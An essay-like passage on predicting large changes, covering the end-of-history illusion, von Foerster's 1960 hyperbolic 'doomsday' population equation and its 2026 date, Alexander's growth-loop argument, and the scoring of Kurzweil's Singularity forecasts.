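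They found the same gap when they asked about values, such as the importance of success or security, and about favourites, such as music, food and best friends. In a smaller study of 170 people, participants would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 for a concert next week by the band that was their favourite ten years ago. The researchers concluded that people at every age believe they have now become who they will always be. They suggested that this is because people like themselves as they are, and because they mistake the difficulty of imagining a change for evidence that it is unlikely.

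The design compares predictions with memories, which is a serious weakness. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, pointed out that nobody had followed the participants to see how much they changed. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to meet this objection with MIDUS, a survey that measured the personalities of 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. On an index where 1 means no change, the Americans scored 0.52. In the researchers' own sample, remembered change scored 0.51 and predicted change 0.65. This suggests that people remembered past change about accurately and predicted too little future change, but the two groups lived in different countries and answered different questionnaires.

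The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, whose argument Berreby reported for Big Think, also objected that people can expect to change without being able to say how. Suppose that each of someone's five favourites has a 30 percent chance of changing within ten years, independently of the others. Her best guess about each one is that it will stay the same, so she makes no mistake by answering "the same" five times, even though the chance that at least one will change is 83 percent. The researchers' supplement gives this objection some support. They had originally let people answer on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", and on that scale the effect was only about a third as large as in the yes-or-no version they published.

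They asked another 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person", and the gap remained. That question avoids Ellenberg's objection, though it still relies on memory.

Later researchers used MIDUS to compare predictions with what happened. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, followed 2,390 Americans who had rated their lives from 0 to 10 and predicted their rating ten years ahead. About 38 percent predicted the right amount of change, 26 percent too much and 36 percent too little. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, analysed the same survey and reached the opposite conclusion. They compared people to lifts in a skyscraper, whose average height hardly changes although every lift is moving. Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end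 of history illusion'*, agreed that ratings changed more than people predicted, by an average of 0.97 points up or down instead of 0.82. But they replied that the direction of change matters, and that people in their thirties, forties and fifties had on average expected too much improvement.

The lift example also shows a problem with measuring change this way. If a lift is equally likely to go up or down five floors, the best single guess of its later position is its current floor, even though it is certain to move. Even an ideal forecaster would therefore seem to suffer from the illusion whenever the direction of change was uncertain. This must account for some of the measured gap, but the studies do not show how much.

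The effect also varies with what researchers ask about and whom they ask. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, found that Americans rated personality as changing less over a lifetime than almost anything else on a list that included health and income. In records from about 167,000 people in four countries, personality changed about as much as those things, and often more. The misjudgement appeared to be specific to personality. Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura, in work described in The Psychologist, found that Japanese and American people differ in how strongly they show the illusion.

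Findings about personal change are therefore weak evidence about people's beliefs about history. Jarrett asked whether the bias extends even to other people, let alone to human culture, which can't be determined from the original experiments. One of the two suggested causes, that people are pleased with themselves, doesn't clearly apply to views of history held by people who dislike the age they live in. The other, that change is hard to imagine, might apply, since a new political system is at least as hard to imagine as a new taste in music.

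The experiments found that people predict too little change. If this illusion did apply to history, it would count against Fukuyama, who in 1989 saw great changes behind him and few ahead, but not against Vinge, who expected far more change in the next few decades than in the last few. DeBoer's suspicion about Vinge may still be correct, but it would need different evidence, such as how often people in earlier centuries expected an enormous change within their lifetimes and how often one came.

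## The 1960 "doomsday" equation: a singularity date that has passed

In *Doomsday*, an article in the journal *Science*, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot (1960) forecast an enormous change within a lifetime and gave an exact day for it, Friday 13 November 2026. Von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois, and his co-authors fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population and found that the curve became infinite late in 2026. The curve is hyperbolic, so it has a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. It describes population, not machines, but it rests on a loop much like Good's, in which more minds make growth faster.

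### How a population formula reaches infinity

The growth rate of a population is its yearly births minus its yearly deaths, divided by its size. If this rate is constant, the population grows exponentially. If the rate falls as the population grows, the result is a logistic curve, which biologists had observed in fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes.

Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that humans might be different because they can communicate. Animals that cannot cooperate compete for a limited supply of food. People form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect one player in a game against nature. A larger population might then be better at avoiding hazards and producing food, so its growth rate would rise with the number of people, *N*. They assumed a growth rate of *a*·*N*^(1/*k*), where *a* and *k* are constants to estimate from the data. The number of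 people added per year is the growth rate times *N*, which gives

d*N*/d*t* = *a*·*N*^(1+1/*k*).

The simplest case is *k* = 1, where doubling the population doubles its growth rate. The equation then implies that 1/*N* falls by the same amount, *a*, every year. A quantity that falls by a constant amount must reach zero on a definite date, and when 1/*N* is zero, *N* is infinite. For other values of *k* the same holds for *N*^(−1/*k*), and the solution is

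*N* = *K*/(*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*,

where *t*₀ is the date of the singularity and *K* is a constant equal to (*k*/*a*)^*k*.

In this solution, *N* doubles when (*t*₀ − *t*)^*k* halves, which takes (1 − 2^(−1/*k*)) times the years remaining before *t*₀. When *k* is close to one, each doubling takes about half the time left, so infinitely many doublings fit in before *t*₀. With the value of *k* that the three researchers found, their formula gives a factor of 0.503, but they printed 0.445.

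### Twenty-four estimates and a birthday

They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the equation to them. The best fit put the singularity at 2026.87, give or take 5.50 years, with *K* at 1.79 × 10^11 and *k* at 0.990. The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7 percent. Because *k* is close to one, the growth rate in this fit is almost proportional to the population. *K* is the population one year before the singularity, 179 billion.

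The error range runs from 2021 to 2032, so the choice of an exact day, von Foerster's 115th birthday, was a joke. According to KOSMO's *Freitag, der 13* (2026), the *New York Times* reported at the time that he had picked a symbolic date within the range.

He and his colleagues claimed, more seriously, that the date was stable. They said that Charlemagne, using their formula and the evidence of his day, could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They considered themselves in a much better position because they had to extrapolate only 4 percent beyond their last observation.

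That percentage is misleading because it counts calendar years. Measured in doublings, the extrapolation was longer than the record it was based on. The fitted curve rises by a factor of about 28, or nearly five doublings, between the time of Christ and 1958. It then doubles five more times in the 67 years up to late 2024, and infinitely many times in the last two years before the singularity date.

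The claim about Charlemagne also assumes that he would have chosen the right kind of curve and the right stretch of history. In an October 2026 essay in *Science*, quoted by Nautilus, the economist Javier Birchenall imagined an observer in 200 BCE who extended Neolithic trends and so expected today's population by the year 1000. The hyperbola may also fit much less than the past two millennia. It gives about 95 million people for the time of Christ, while most modern estimates are about twice that or higher. Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, told the Austrian press agency APA that the model matches the data extraordinarily well from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*.

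Von Foerster and his colleagues knew that the formula did not hold for the very distant past. When they ran it backwards for fun, it placed a solitary "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, roughly eight times the age that astronomers then gave the universe. They explained that the assumption of communication is meaningless that far back.

The formula also gives impossible results near its singularity date. According to KOSMO, demographers objected that the doubling time cannot shrink without limit, since a pregnancy alone lasts about nine months. The formula has the population doubling in nine months by the spring of 2025, which would have required every woman and girl alive to bear twins. Its growth rate becomes implausible well before then, passing 5 percent a year in 2007. Few countries have ever had many more than 50 births a year per thousand people, and even that rate would give 5 percent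 growth only if nobody died.

### Thirty good years

The science-policy researcher Roger Pielke (2026) compared the formula with the outcome on the predicted date. The formula gives about 2.8 billion people for 1960, when there were 3 billion, and 5.0 billion for 1990, three years after the world passed that number. For 2020 it gives 26.6 billion. The UN's estimate for 2026 is about 8.3 billion. The forecast is far too high even at the upper end of its error range, because moving the singularity to 2032 without changing the other constants still gives more than 30 billion people in late 2026.

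Popular Science (2026) gives the years when the world's population reached four, five and eight billion. These dates and Pielke's figure for 1960 allow a closer comparison with the formula, whose values here are for the start of each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | World (billions) | Formula's yearly growth since the row above | World's yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
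| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 | – | – |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| 2022 | 37 | 8 | 5.9% | 1.3% |

World population was ahead of the formula for more than thirty years. *Papers on World Population*, a list on Umpleby's website, includes his 1987 piece in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and on these figures the title was correct. The historian Alan MacEachern, in an essay that SciTechDaily (2026) adapted, says the population began to fall behind around 1993.

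The formula does much worse in the growth columns. World population growth peaked at about 2.3 percent in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. The formula gave only 1.6 percent for that year. This faster growth pushed the actual population above the formula's, which took three decades to catch up. During most of that time, the actual growth rate was falling while the formula's was rising. The equation's central assumption, that more people mean faster growth, had stopped holding in the 1960s. "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right," the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science. Anyone who compared only the totals in 1990 would still have called the equation a success.

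Birchenall writes that hyperbolic growth like von Foerster's consistently outperformed conventional projections, which were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s. Dean Spears, an economic demographer at the University of Texas, told Popular Science that there was never any reason to think such growth would continue, and that population experts knew this at the time. Both claims can be true, because the formula happened to be steep enough to give better totals for a generation, even though demographers had a better account of where growth comes from.

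### A projection or a forecast?

*Science* printed letters from mathematicians and demographers who called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd". Umpleby's list includes a reply by the three researchers from April 1962, whose title contrasted "projections" with "forecasts". In demography, a projection works out what will happen if certain assumptions hold, while a forecast also claims that they will hold. The subtitle of the 1960 article is a projection, since it predicts an infinite population only if the growth of the past two thousand years continues. On this reading, the prediction did not fail in November 2026, because the condition had not held for sixty years. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported within weeks that von Foerster did not believe in the infinite population. He wanted to show that any population growing at an accelerating rate is heading for trouble.

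This defence fits the subtitle better than the rest of the article, which makes forecasts. Von Foerster and his colleagues also wrote that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years". They concluded "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep people fed for at least three more generations, so that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "be squeezed to death". The forecast about food has held up quite well so far.

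Readers also used the equation as a forecast. MacEachern found it in textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography, where it was usually taken at face value. A witness from the chemical industry told a Canadian parliamentary committee in 1963 that the coming population explosion made pesticides necessary. In a 1971 abortion case before the US Supreme Court, the equation was cited as a reason the government had no compelling interest in a larger population.

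Pielke concludes from the conditional that the trend could not last, because an infinite population is impossible. Hut drew the same lesson from singularities in physics, but this calculation also sets a deadline. The trend had to break before 2026 or soon after, and it broke in the 1960s. The argument does not show how the trend would end. Smaller families ended it, but mass death from crowding could have ended it too.

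The three researchers proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population constant as a thermostat holds a temperature. They calculated that this would require cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

The case for crediting the warning with preventing a population disaster is weak. Spears thinks birth rates would probably have fallen without the coercive programmes that fear of overpopulation encouraged, such as India's forced sterilisations and China's one-child policy. Speakers at the Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference* (2026), which the physicist Victor Yakovenko organised in Vienna on 12 and 13 November, discussed whether warnings can prevent the disasters they predict. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even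 if they're wrong* (2026) reports that they cited acid rain and the ozone layer, where dire predictions helped bring about action against pollution. They also worried that frightening predictions about AI can have the opposite effect, by advertising the technology's power and attracting investment.

### Moving the date

Researchers still fit curves of this kind, and the dates they get depend heavily on the details. One reason is that the time left equals *k* divided by the current growth rate. This rule is a simplified form of the formula for *t*₀ in *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the equation. The fitted curve was growing at about 1.5 percent a year in 1960, which left 67 years. Using the same *k* with the actual growth rate of 2.3 percent in 1963 would have given 43 years and a doomsday in 2006.

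Yakovenko (2025), in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the exercise with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that population at first grew exponentially, doubling about every two thousand years. Growth then sped up gradually and became hyperbolic only around 1700, with a singularity in 2030. He attributes the last change to the Industrial Revolution and the burning of fossil fuels, and supports this with a linear relation between population and the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide from 1700 to 2000. The relation is suggestive, but many other things also grew with population in those centuries.

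With *k* equal to one, a graph of 1/*N* is a straight line that hits zero at the singularity. Yakovenko found that in the twenty-first century the real line bends away before reaching zero. He replaced the hyperbola with a formula that bends the same way, which turns the singularity into a population peak in 2030. The formula is symmetrical about that year, so extending it would put the world back at its 1990 population by 2070. The UN instead projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The two forecasts will be easy to tell apart within a couple of decades. The UN's date also calls for caution, because fertility is hard to predict more than about ten years ahead, according to the demographer Peter McDonald, quoted in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026).

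The physicists Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, borrowed an equation from the study of glass. The growth rate is proportional to e^(*KN*), where *N* is the population and *K* is a different constant from von Foerster's. If *K* is zero, growth is exponential. If *K* is negative, growth slows as the population rises, and a simplified form of the equation gives the logistic curve. If *K* is positive, the population becomes infinite at a finite date, and von Foerster's formula approximates this case. In their best fit, *K* switches from positive to negative around 1970. Had it stayed positive, the singularity could have come as early as 2053.

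The two models describe much the same twentieth-century growth, but their singularity dates are 27 years apart, so a good fit to the past does not determine the date. The glass equation also does not explain the switch. *K* stands for every social and economic influence at once, and its sign changes to fit the data. A forecaster with this equation in 1960 still could not have known that the change was coming.

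The same article contains a scenario in which a crisis suddenly limits the earth to two billion people and the world loses half its population by 2064. Zaccone told Gizmodo that this was "not a forecast" but an illustration, much as the Illinois researchers had said of their own result.

### The link that broke

Falling death rates explain why growth accelerated and why the acceleration had to stop. Suppose a country has 40 births and 35 deaths a year per thousand people, so it grows by 0.5 percent. If better food, sanitation and medicine cut deaths to 10, growth rises to 3 percent although nobody is having more children. But even if all deaths stopped, growth could not exceed 4 percent at that birth rate. Ediev and Spears both say this is mainly what happened, with the survival of children making the largest difference. Once most children survived, further falls in death rates could add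 little to growth.

Births then fell too. Parents who earned more, had more schooling and lived in cities chose to have fewer children, and contraception made that choice easier. Ediev points to surveys in which people almost everywhere say they want about two children. He concludes that humanity already had a built-in peoplo-stat.

But he thinks the hyperbola was more than a bad extrapolation. It may reflect a real feedback, in which larger populations produce more knowledge, and knowledge helps more people survive. The economist Michael Kremer had tested a version of this idea in 1993. He reasoned that an invention, once made, can serve any number of people, so a population with more potential inventors should advance faster. He found that among societies with no contact with each other, those that started with larger populations had faster technological change and population growth.

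"1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled", a blog post by Scott Alexander (2019), applied the same reasoning to the world economy. For most of history, he argues, people lived close to subsistence, and extra output went into feeding extra people. Some of these people had new ideas, which raised output again. This loop shortened the economy's doubling time, on a trend that would have made output infinite in the early twenty-first century. Around 1960 the doubling time stopped shrinking. New ideas still raised output, but the extra output no longer led to more people, so the number of potential inventors stopped keeping pace.

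Alexander's account also changes the picture of the Industrial Revolution, which Shalizi proposes as a singularity that has already happened. Alexander suggests that it may not have been a break in the growth of total output. The economy began to grow faster than people could reproduce, so income per person rose. The sudden rise on a graph of incomes would then be part of one smooth hyperbola in total output.

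Alexander calls the post very speculative and credits most of its good ideas to Paul Christiano, an AI researcher. He admits that the case depends on judging many heavily transformed graphs by eye, and that Britain's figures follow a hyperbola only between about 1650 and 1850. Another weakness is that estimates of world output before the nineteenth century are largely population estimates multiplied by an assumed income near subsistence. The hyperbola in output therefore partly repeats the one in population and shouldn't count as a second piece of evidence.

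### Could machines restore the loop?

Industrial machines replaced some of the missing workers, but, as Alexander puts it, tractors can't invent things. If machines could do research, extra output could buy more researchers without waiting for people to be born and grow up, and the old loop would run again with machines in place of people. Alexander thinks this could bring back hyperbolic growth even if the machines were not much smarter than humans.

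For that to happen, machines would have to do all of the research. If every project still needed a fixed amount of human attention, the number of available people would still limit the pace of research. The supply of machine researchers would also have to grow with the economy, so chips and electricity could not become scarce faster than people learned to make more of them.

The most doubtful condition concerns the difficulty of discovery. Suppose that output doubles and pays for twice as many researchers. Technology will then advance faster than before if the remaining problems are one and a half times as hard, but more slowly if they are three times as hard. Alexander mentions that the easiest discoveries tend to come first, and that growth has not accelerated since 1960 even though a growing share of people have become researchers. This counts against an easy return to the old path but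 doesn't rule it out, because machines might multiply much faster than human researchers ever did.

Even if the loop does return, it may be weak. The time left before the singularity is *k* divided by the growth rate. If each doubling of output doubles the growth rate, *k* is 1, and an economy growing at 3 percent a year is 33 years from its singularity. If each doubling raises the growth rate by only 7 percent, *k* is about 10 and the wait is 330 years. Both curves are hyperbolic, but only the first would matter to anyone now alive. In either case, something would run short before output became infinite. Alexander accepts this but expects that life could become very strange first.

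Birchenall extends his criticism of von Foerster to forecasts about AI. He argues that present rates of progress may be real and have large consequences without making endless acceleration inevitable. He makes the same point about population with a mock doomsday that applies Japan's yearly loss of 0.77 percent to the whole world until nobody is left. His objection to treating a temporary pattern as a law applies equally to anyone who assumes that the steady growth since 1960 must continue. If machines have restored the loop, the first sign would be the growth rate of output rising as output rose. Total output could look normal for years afterwards, just as total population did after 1963.

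## Kurzweil's 2045: exponential curves and the record of dated predictions

Unlike von Foerster's formula, which became infinite on a particular date, Ray Kurzweil's curves never become infinite, yet his dates are the best known in the field. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, quotes two of them. He expects AI to match every human ability by 2029, and he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by 2045 by merging with machines. The second is what he means by the Singularity. Kurzweil has also published well over a hundred smaller predictions whose dates have passed, so people can check how well his method works.

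### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) complained that earlier generations had expected the future to be much like their present. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) argued instead that the basic measures of information technology follow smooth exponential curves. His main example was the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys. He said that wars and recessions do not disturb these curves, but granted that nobody can predict which company or technical standard will win.

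Kurzweil gives two reasons for the exponential curves. Engineers use the latest technology to design the next, so improvements build on one another, and when a technology reaches its limits, researchers have a strong incentive to replace it. Each technology follows a logistic curve, or S-curve. When engineers in the 1950s could no longer make vacuum tubes smaller or cheaper, they turned to transistors, which began a new S-curve, and then to integrated circuits. Kurzweil counts Moore's law as the fifth stage in a series that starts with the machines that tabulated the 1890 US census. He argues that a line drawn across the successive S-curves is exponential. He thinks it is even a little steeper, because the doubling time has shortened, but it still has a finite value at every date.

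Successive S-curves add up to an exponential only if the steps are regular. If each new technology improves performance a hundredfold over ten years and then stalls, performance doubles about every eighteen months. If later technologies bring only a tenfold improvement in the same time, the doubling time becomes three years. Kurzweil's explanation gives a good reason to expect that researchers will look for the next technology, but not that they will find it on time or that it will improve performance as much as the last. Szilard, for example, had a strong incentive to find an element for his chain reaction, but failed for five years.

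The law applies only to information technology. When critics mocked it by extrapolating the number of blades on a razor, Kurzweil replied that shavers "are not (yet) an information technology". He thinks information is special because storing or moving a bit takes almost no material. The distinction is reasonable but hard to apply in advance. In 2010 he wrote that medicine had just become an information technology, and pointed out that the cost of reading DNA had halved every year since 1990. Two years later, Jack Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. The law does not help determine which of these trends matters more for predicting when a disease will become curable.

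The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes another of Kurzweil's forecasts, that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. This forecast can't be checked the way a forecast of calculations per dollar can, because there is no unit for progress in general.

### How he arrives at 2029 and 2045

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimated that a machine would need about 10^16 calculations per second to do what a human brain does, and he expected that much computing power to cost a thousand dollars by around 2020. He expected the software to take until 2029 and thought it would come largely from scanning and imitating the brain.

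For 2045, Kurzweil compared machines with all of humanity. Ten billion brains at 10^16 calculations per second each make 10^26 in total. On his curve, a thousand dollars would buy that much computing power by the mid-2040s. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, each year's new hardware would have a billion times the power of all human brains combined.

The 2045 date comes from Kurzweil's decision that a billion times is enough to count as a Singularity. The curve has no special point at that year, since a quantity that doubles every year becomes 1,024 times larger over any ten years. Going from 10^16 to 10^26 in the twenty-five years after 2020 takes 33 doublings of about nine months each. At that rate, if he had chosen a million times instead, the date would have been roughly seven years earlier.

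This makes the forecast fairly insensitive to mistakes about the brain, since even a thousandfold error moves the date by less than a decade. But it is very sensitive to the doubling time. At two years per doubling, the 33 doublings take until about 2086. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, of the research group Epoch, estimated in 2022 that the performance per dollar of graphics processors, the chips behind most modern AI, had doubled about every two and a half years since 2006. At that rate, the threshold falls after 2100. AI companies have made up for slower price declines by spending far more on each system, which makes the 2029 forecast more plausible. This helps the 2045 forecast much less, because spending that has reached a trillion dollars cannot grow many thousands of times larger.

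The 2029 forecast is also much easier to resolve. In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges conversing with it by text would take it for a person. They agreed on detailed rules, including three judges and two-hour interviews, which are much harder to pass than a five-minute chat. Kurzweil set no comparable test for 2045. The calculating power of the world's computers can be roughly measured, but he called the Singularity a profound transformation of human capability, and people could disagree for years about whether that had happened.

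In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept both dates. He still expected people to merge with AI, through tiny devices that would connect the brain to remote computers. He now wrote of augmenting a person's computing power millions of times. His 2005 figure of a billion measured something different, comparing the machines created in one year with the whole of humanity. Other people's opinions had changed more than his. Most experts thought 2029 was far too early when he first gave that date, but by 2024 several heads of AI companies expected human-level AI at about the same time or sooner.

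### Ceilings and milestones

The usual objection to extending an exponential is that it may be the beginning of a logistic curve. It is possible to calculate how well a logistic curve hides its ceiling. If *E* is the value on the exponential and *L* is the ceiling, the logistic curve that starts out the same way has the value

*E*/(1 + *E*/*L*).

The percentage by which the logistic curve falls below the exponential therefore equals the percentage of its ceiling that it has reached. At 10 percent of the ceiling it is 10 percent below the exponential, and at half the ceiling it is 50 percent below. If the exponential doubles every year, growth takes a little over three years to go from 10 percent of the ceiling to half. A forecaster whose measurements are wrong by 10 percent either way would have about three years' warning before growth was halfway to its limit.

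Kurzweil accepts that every technology has a limit and that computing as a whole does too. He calculated that machines will reach the physical limits of computation late this century. He and his critics therefore disagree about whether the next S-curve will arrive in time, and the smoothness of the trend so far cannot settle that question.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who makes forecasts with S-curves, came to the opposite conclusion from much the same evidence. In 2002 he collected thirteen lists of great turning points since the big bang and used the gaps between them to measure how fast the world was changing. He fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to the gaps and preferred the logistic, which implied that change was then at its fastest and would slow down. Kurzweil used Modis's collection in *The Singularity Is Near* to argue for continuing acceleration. Modis accused him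 of mistaking a logistic curve for an exponential and of seeing a "knee" in the curve, although exponentials have no knee.

In 2021 Modis compared the exponential version of the milestone curve with what had happened since. The curve implied that the previous twenty years should have produced about five milestones as important as nuclear energy, the discovery of DNA's structure, the transistor or the Internet, but he could not find one. The test is fair, but it depends heavily on who chooses the milestones, and people often recognise a turning point only long afterwards. Someone repeating the count in 2026 would probably include large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, and would still be several short.

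The best-known chart of the acceleration has a more basic problem. Kurzweil plotted how long ago each milestone happened against the gap between it and the next one, using logarithmic scales on both axes. The points fall close to a straight line that runs down towards the present. But the gap after a milestone can never be longer than the time since it happened, so no point can lie above the diagonal. People also remember recent events in more detail. A list with one great event from a million years ago, one from a hundred thousand, one from ten thousand, and so on has gaps of 900,000, 90,000 and 9,000 years, which form a perfectly straight line. Kelly argued in his 2006 essay that the acceleration on such a chart would always seem to culminate in the year the chart was drawn.

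Critics charged that Kurzweil had picked convenient events, and he answered by plotting fifteen lists from different sources. That deals with any one person's bias, but not with a habit of memory that all the compilers share. The chart also can't support a date. If the line met zero in 2045 instead of 2005, the interval back to the beginning of farming, some ten thousand years ago, would change by less than half a percent. Only the last few milestones affect the date, and people disagree most about those.

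### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves raised a different kind of objection in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They did not dispute the hardware curve. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes their argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from copying brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three unlikely by 2045.

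Their main reason was what they called the "complexity brake". In many fields, each discovery makes the subject look more complicated, so understanding grows more and more slowly. The Dish quotes their chief example, that understanding the structure of the human brain "is getting harder as we learn more", because closer inspection reveals ever more variation among neurons. They thought chips had no such problem, so a doubling of computer speed was little help in predicting when neuroscience would be finished.

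Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen and Greaves had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his book. He argued that software improves quickly too. Computers solved one industrial planning problem about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. This was a single type of problem, and mathematicians had worked very hard on it. Kurzweil also argued that the brain cannot be as complicated as Allen and Greaves believed. The human genome, once compressed, holds about 50 million bytes of information, and only part of that describes the brain. He concluded that most of the brain's detail must come from repeating a few patterns and from learning.

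In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) made the simpler objection that people can scan, model and simulate a system they do not understand, so they may be able to build a mind before they can explain one.

The AI systems of 2025 and 2026 write working software, converse on almost any subject and contribute to research mathematics, which is enough to judge several of these points. Allen and Greaves were right that faster chips would not be sufficient. Engineers also needed new designs, such as the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. But much of the later progress came from training larger networks on more data, so hardware mattered considerably more than Allen and Greaves allowed, which favours Kurzweil.

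Cannon was closest to right about whether AI must wait for neuroscience. Engineers have built capable machines without a detailed account of the brain, so the complexity brake did not stop them. Kurzweil was also wrong to expect brain scans to supply much of the software. The progress came from building something from scratch, the third option on Allen and Greaves's list.

Neuroscience has gone more as Allen and Greaves expected. In 2024 researchers published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has some 86 billion, and a wiring diagram does not explain how a brain works. Kurzweil's argument from the genome proves less than he wanted, because short instructions can produce something very hard to understand. For example, programmers can train a modern neural network with a fairly short program, but they still cannot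 explain much of what the trained network does.

Allen and Greaves also described AI programs as brittle and unable to generalise beyond their narrow subjects. Today's systems still make strange mistakes, but a single one can now translate, program and summarise a legal contract, so the evidence now favours Kurzweil on this point. Their overall conclusion, that the Singularity will not come by 2045, cannot be confirmed for nearly twenty years.

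### Scoring Kurzweil's predictions

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil made many short predictions about the years 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He graded the 2009 predictions himself. In an early version, which IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reproduces, he judged 89 of 108 predictions entirely correct and 13 essentially correct. In a 2010 essay, he counted 147 predictions in the same book and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up the 86 percent that he and his admirers often quote.

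He judged disputed cases generously. He had predicted that people would commonly have personal computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery, and counted this as true because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their blouses. He had also predicted that most portable computers would not have keyboards, and here too he counted music players, along with cameras, as computers. He excused some misses of a few years on the grounds that the book's predictions were for decades, not single years. Yet AI for Good, a United Nations programme, later quoted him as saying that 86 percent of the 147 predictions "were correct to the year".

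Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, asked volunteers to rate Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) divided them into 172 predictions, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. One volunteer rated all 172. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, made a separate assessment. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, who had to judge the statements against the world as it was in 2019 and ignore later changes. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

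| Assessor | Predictions for | True or nearly true | Partly true or undecided | False or nearly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | about 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | about 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The totals for 2019 exceed 100 because of rounding. More than half of those assessments, 52 percent, were in the lowest category.

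The volunteers were imperfect judges because they chose to take part, and some may not have known that a predicted device already existed. The score also depends on how someone divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true, so a failed prediction about transport counted as half right. But these problems are unlikely to explain the gap between 86 percent and 42 percent.

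A score of 42 percent need not be poor, because many of the statements were specific and few people in 1999 would have made them. Armstrong thought even 30 percent much better than chance, and called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment". It is hard to assess his skill more precisely, because he attached no probabilities to his predictions and nobody asked a comparison group to make their own in 1999. Many of the predictions also depend on one another. Someone who expects cheap, tiny computers can turn that belief into twenty statements, which will mostly succeed or fail together.

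The volunteers unanimously marked five of the 2019 predictions false, all of them about virtual reality, such as phone calls with convincing three-dimensional images and artificial touch. They gave the best marks to the predictions that a human underclass would still exist and that the struggle over encryption and privacy would continue. A commenter on Armstrong's first results noticed that Kurzweil tended to overestimate changes in hardware and biology, such as chips made of carbon nanotubes, and did much better on software, such as speech recognition. This is a problem for his theory because its best data are about hardware. Even if the price of a calculation follows a curve, the curve does not show which devices people will build or want to use.

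Perhaps Kurzweil mostly predicts the right things but dates them too early. If he is always about ten years early, most of what he predicted for 2019 should be true by 2029. If change happens at half the speed he expects, it will take until 2039. He made his forecast of a Singularity in 2045 in 2005, so the first error would move it to 2055 and the second to 2085. But capable AI has come much closer to his schedule than virtual reality has, so a single correction is unlikely to fit all his predictions.

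### How far ahead have other forecasts worked?

Kurzweil's results are fairly typical of technological forecasting. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared Americans' predictions with what had happened since and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Specialists were no more accurate in their own fields than other people. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, which fits Kurzweil's record, where the curves have been more accurate than the descriptions of daily life.

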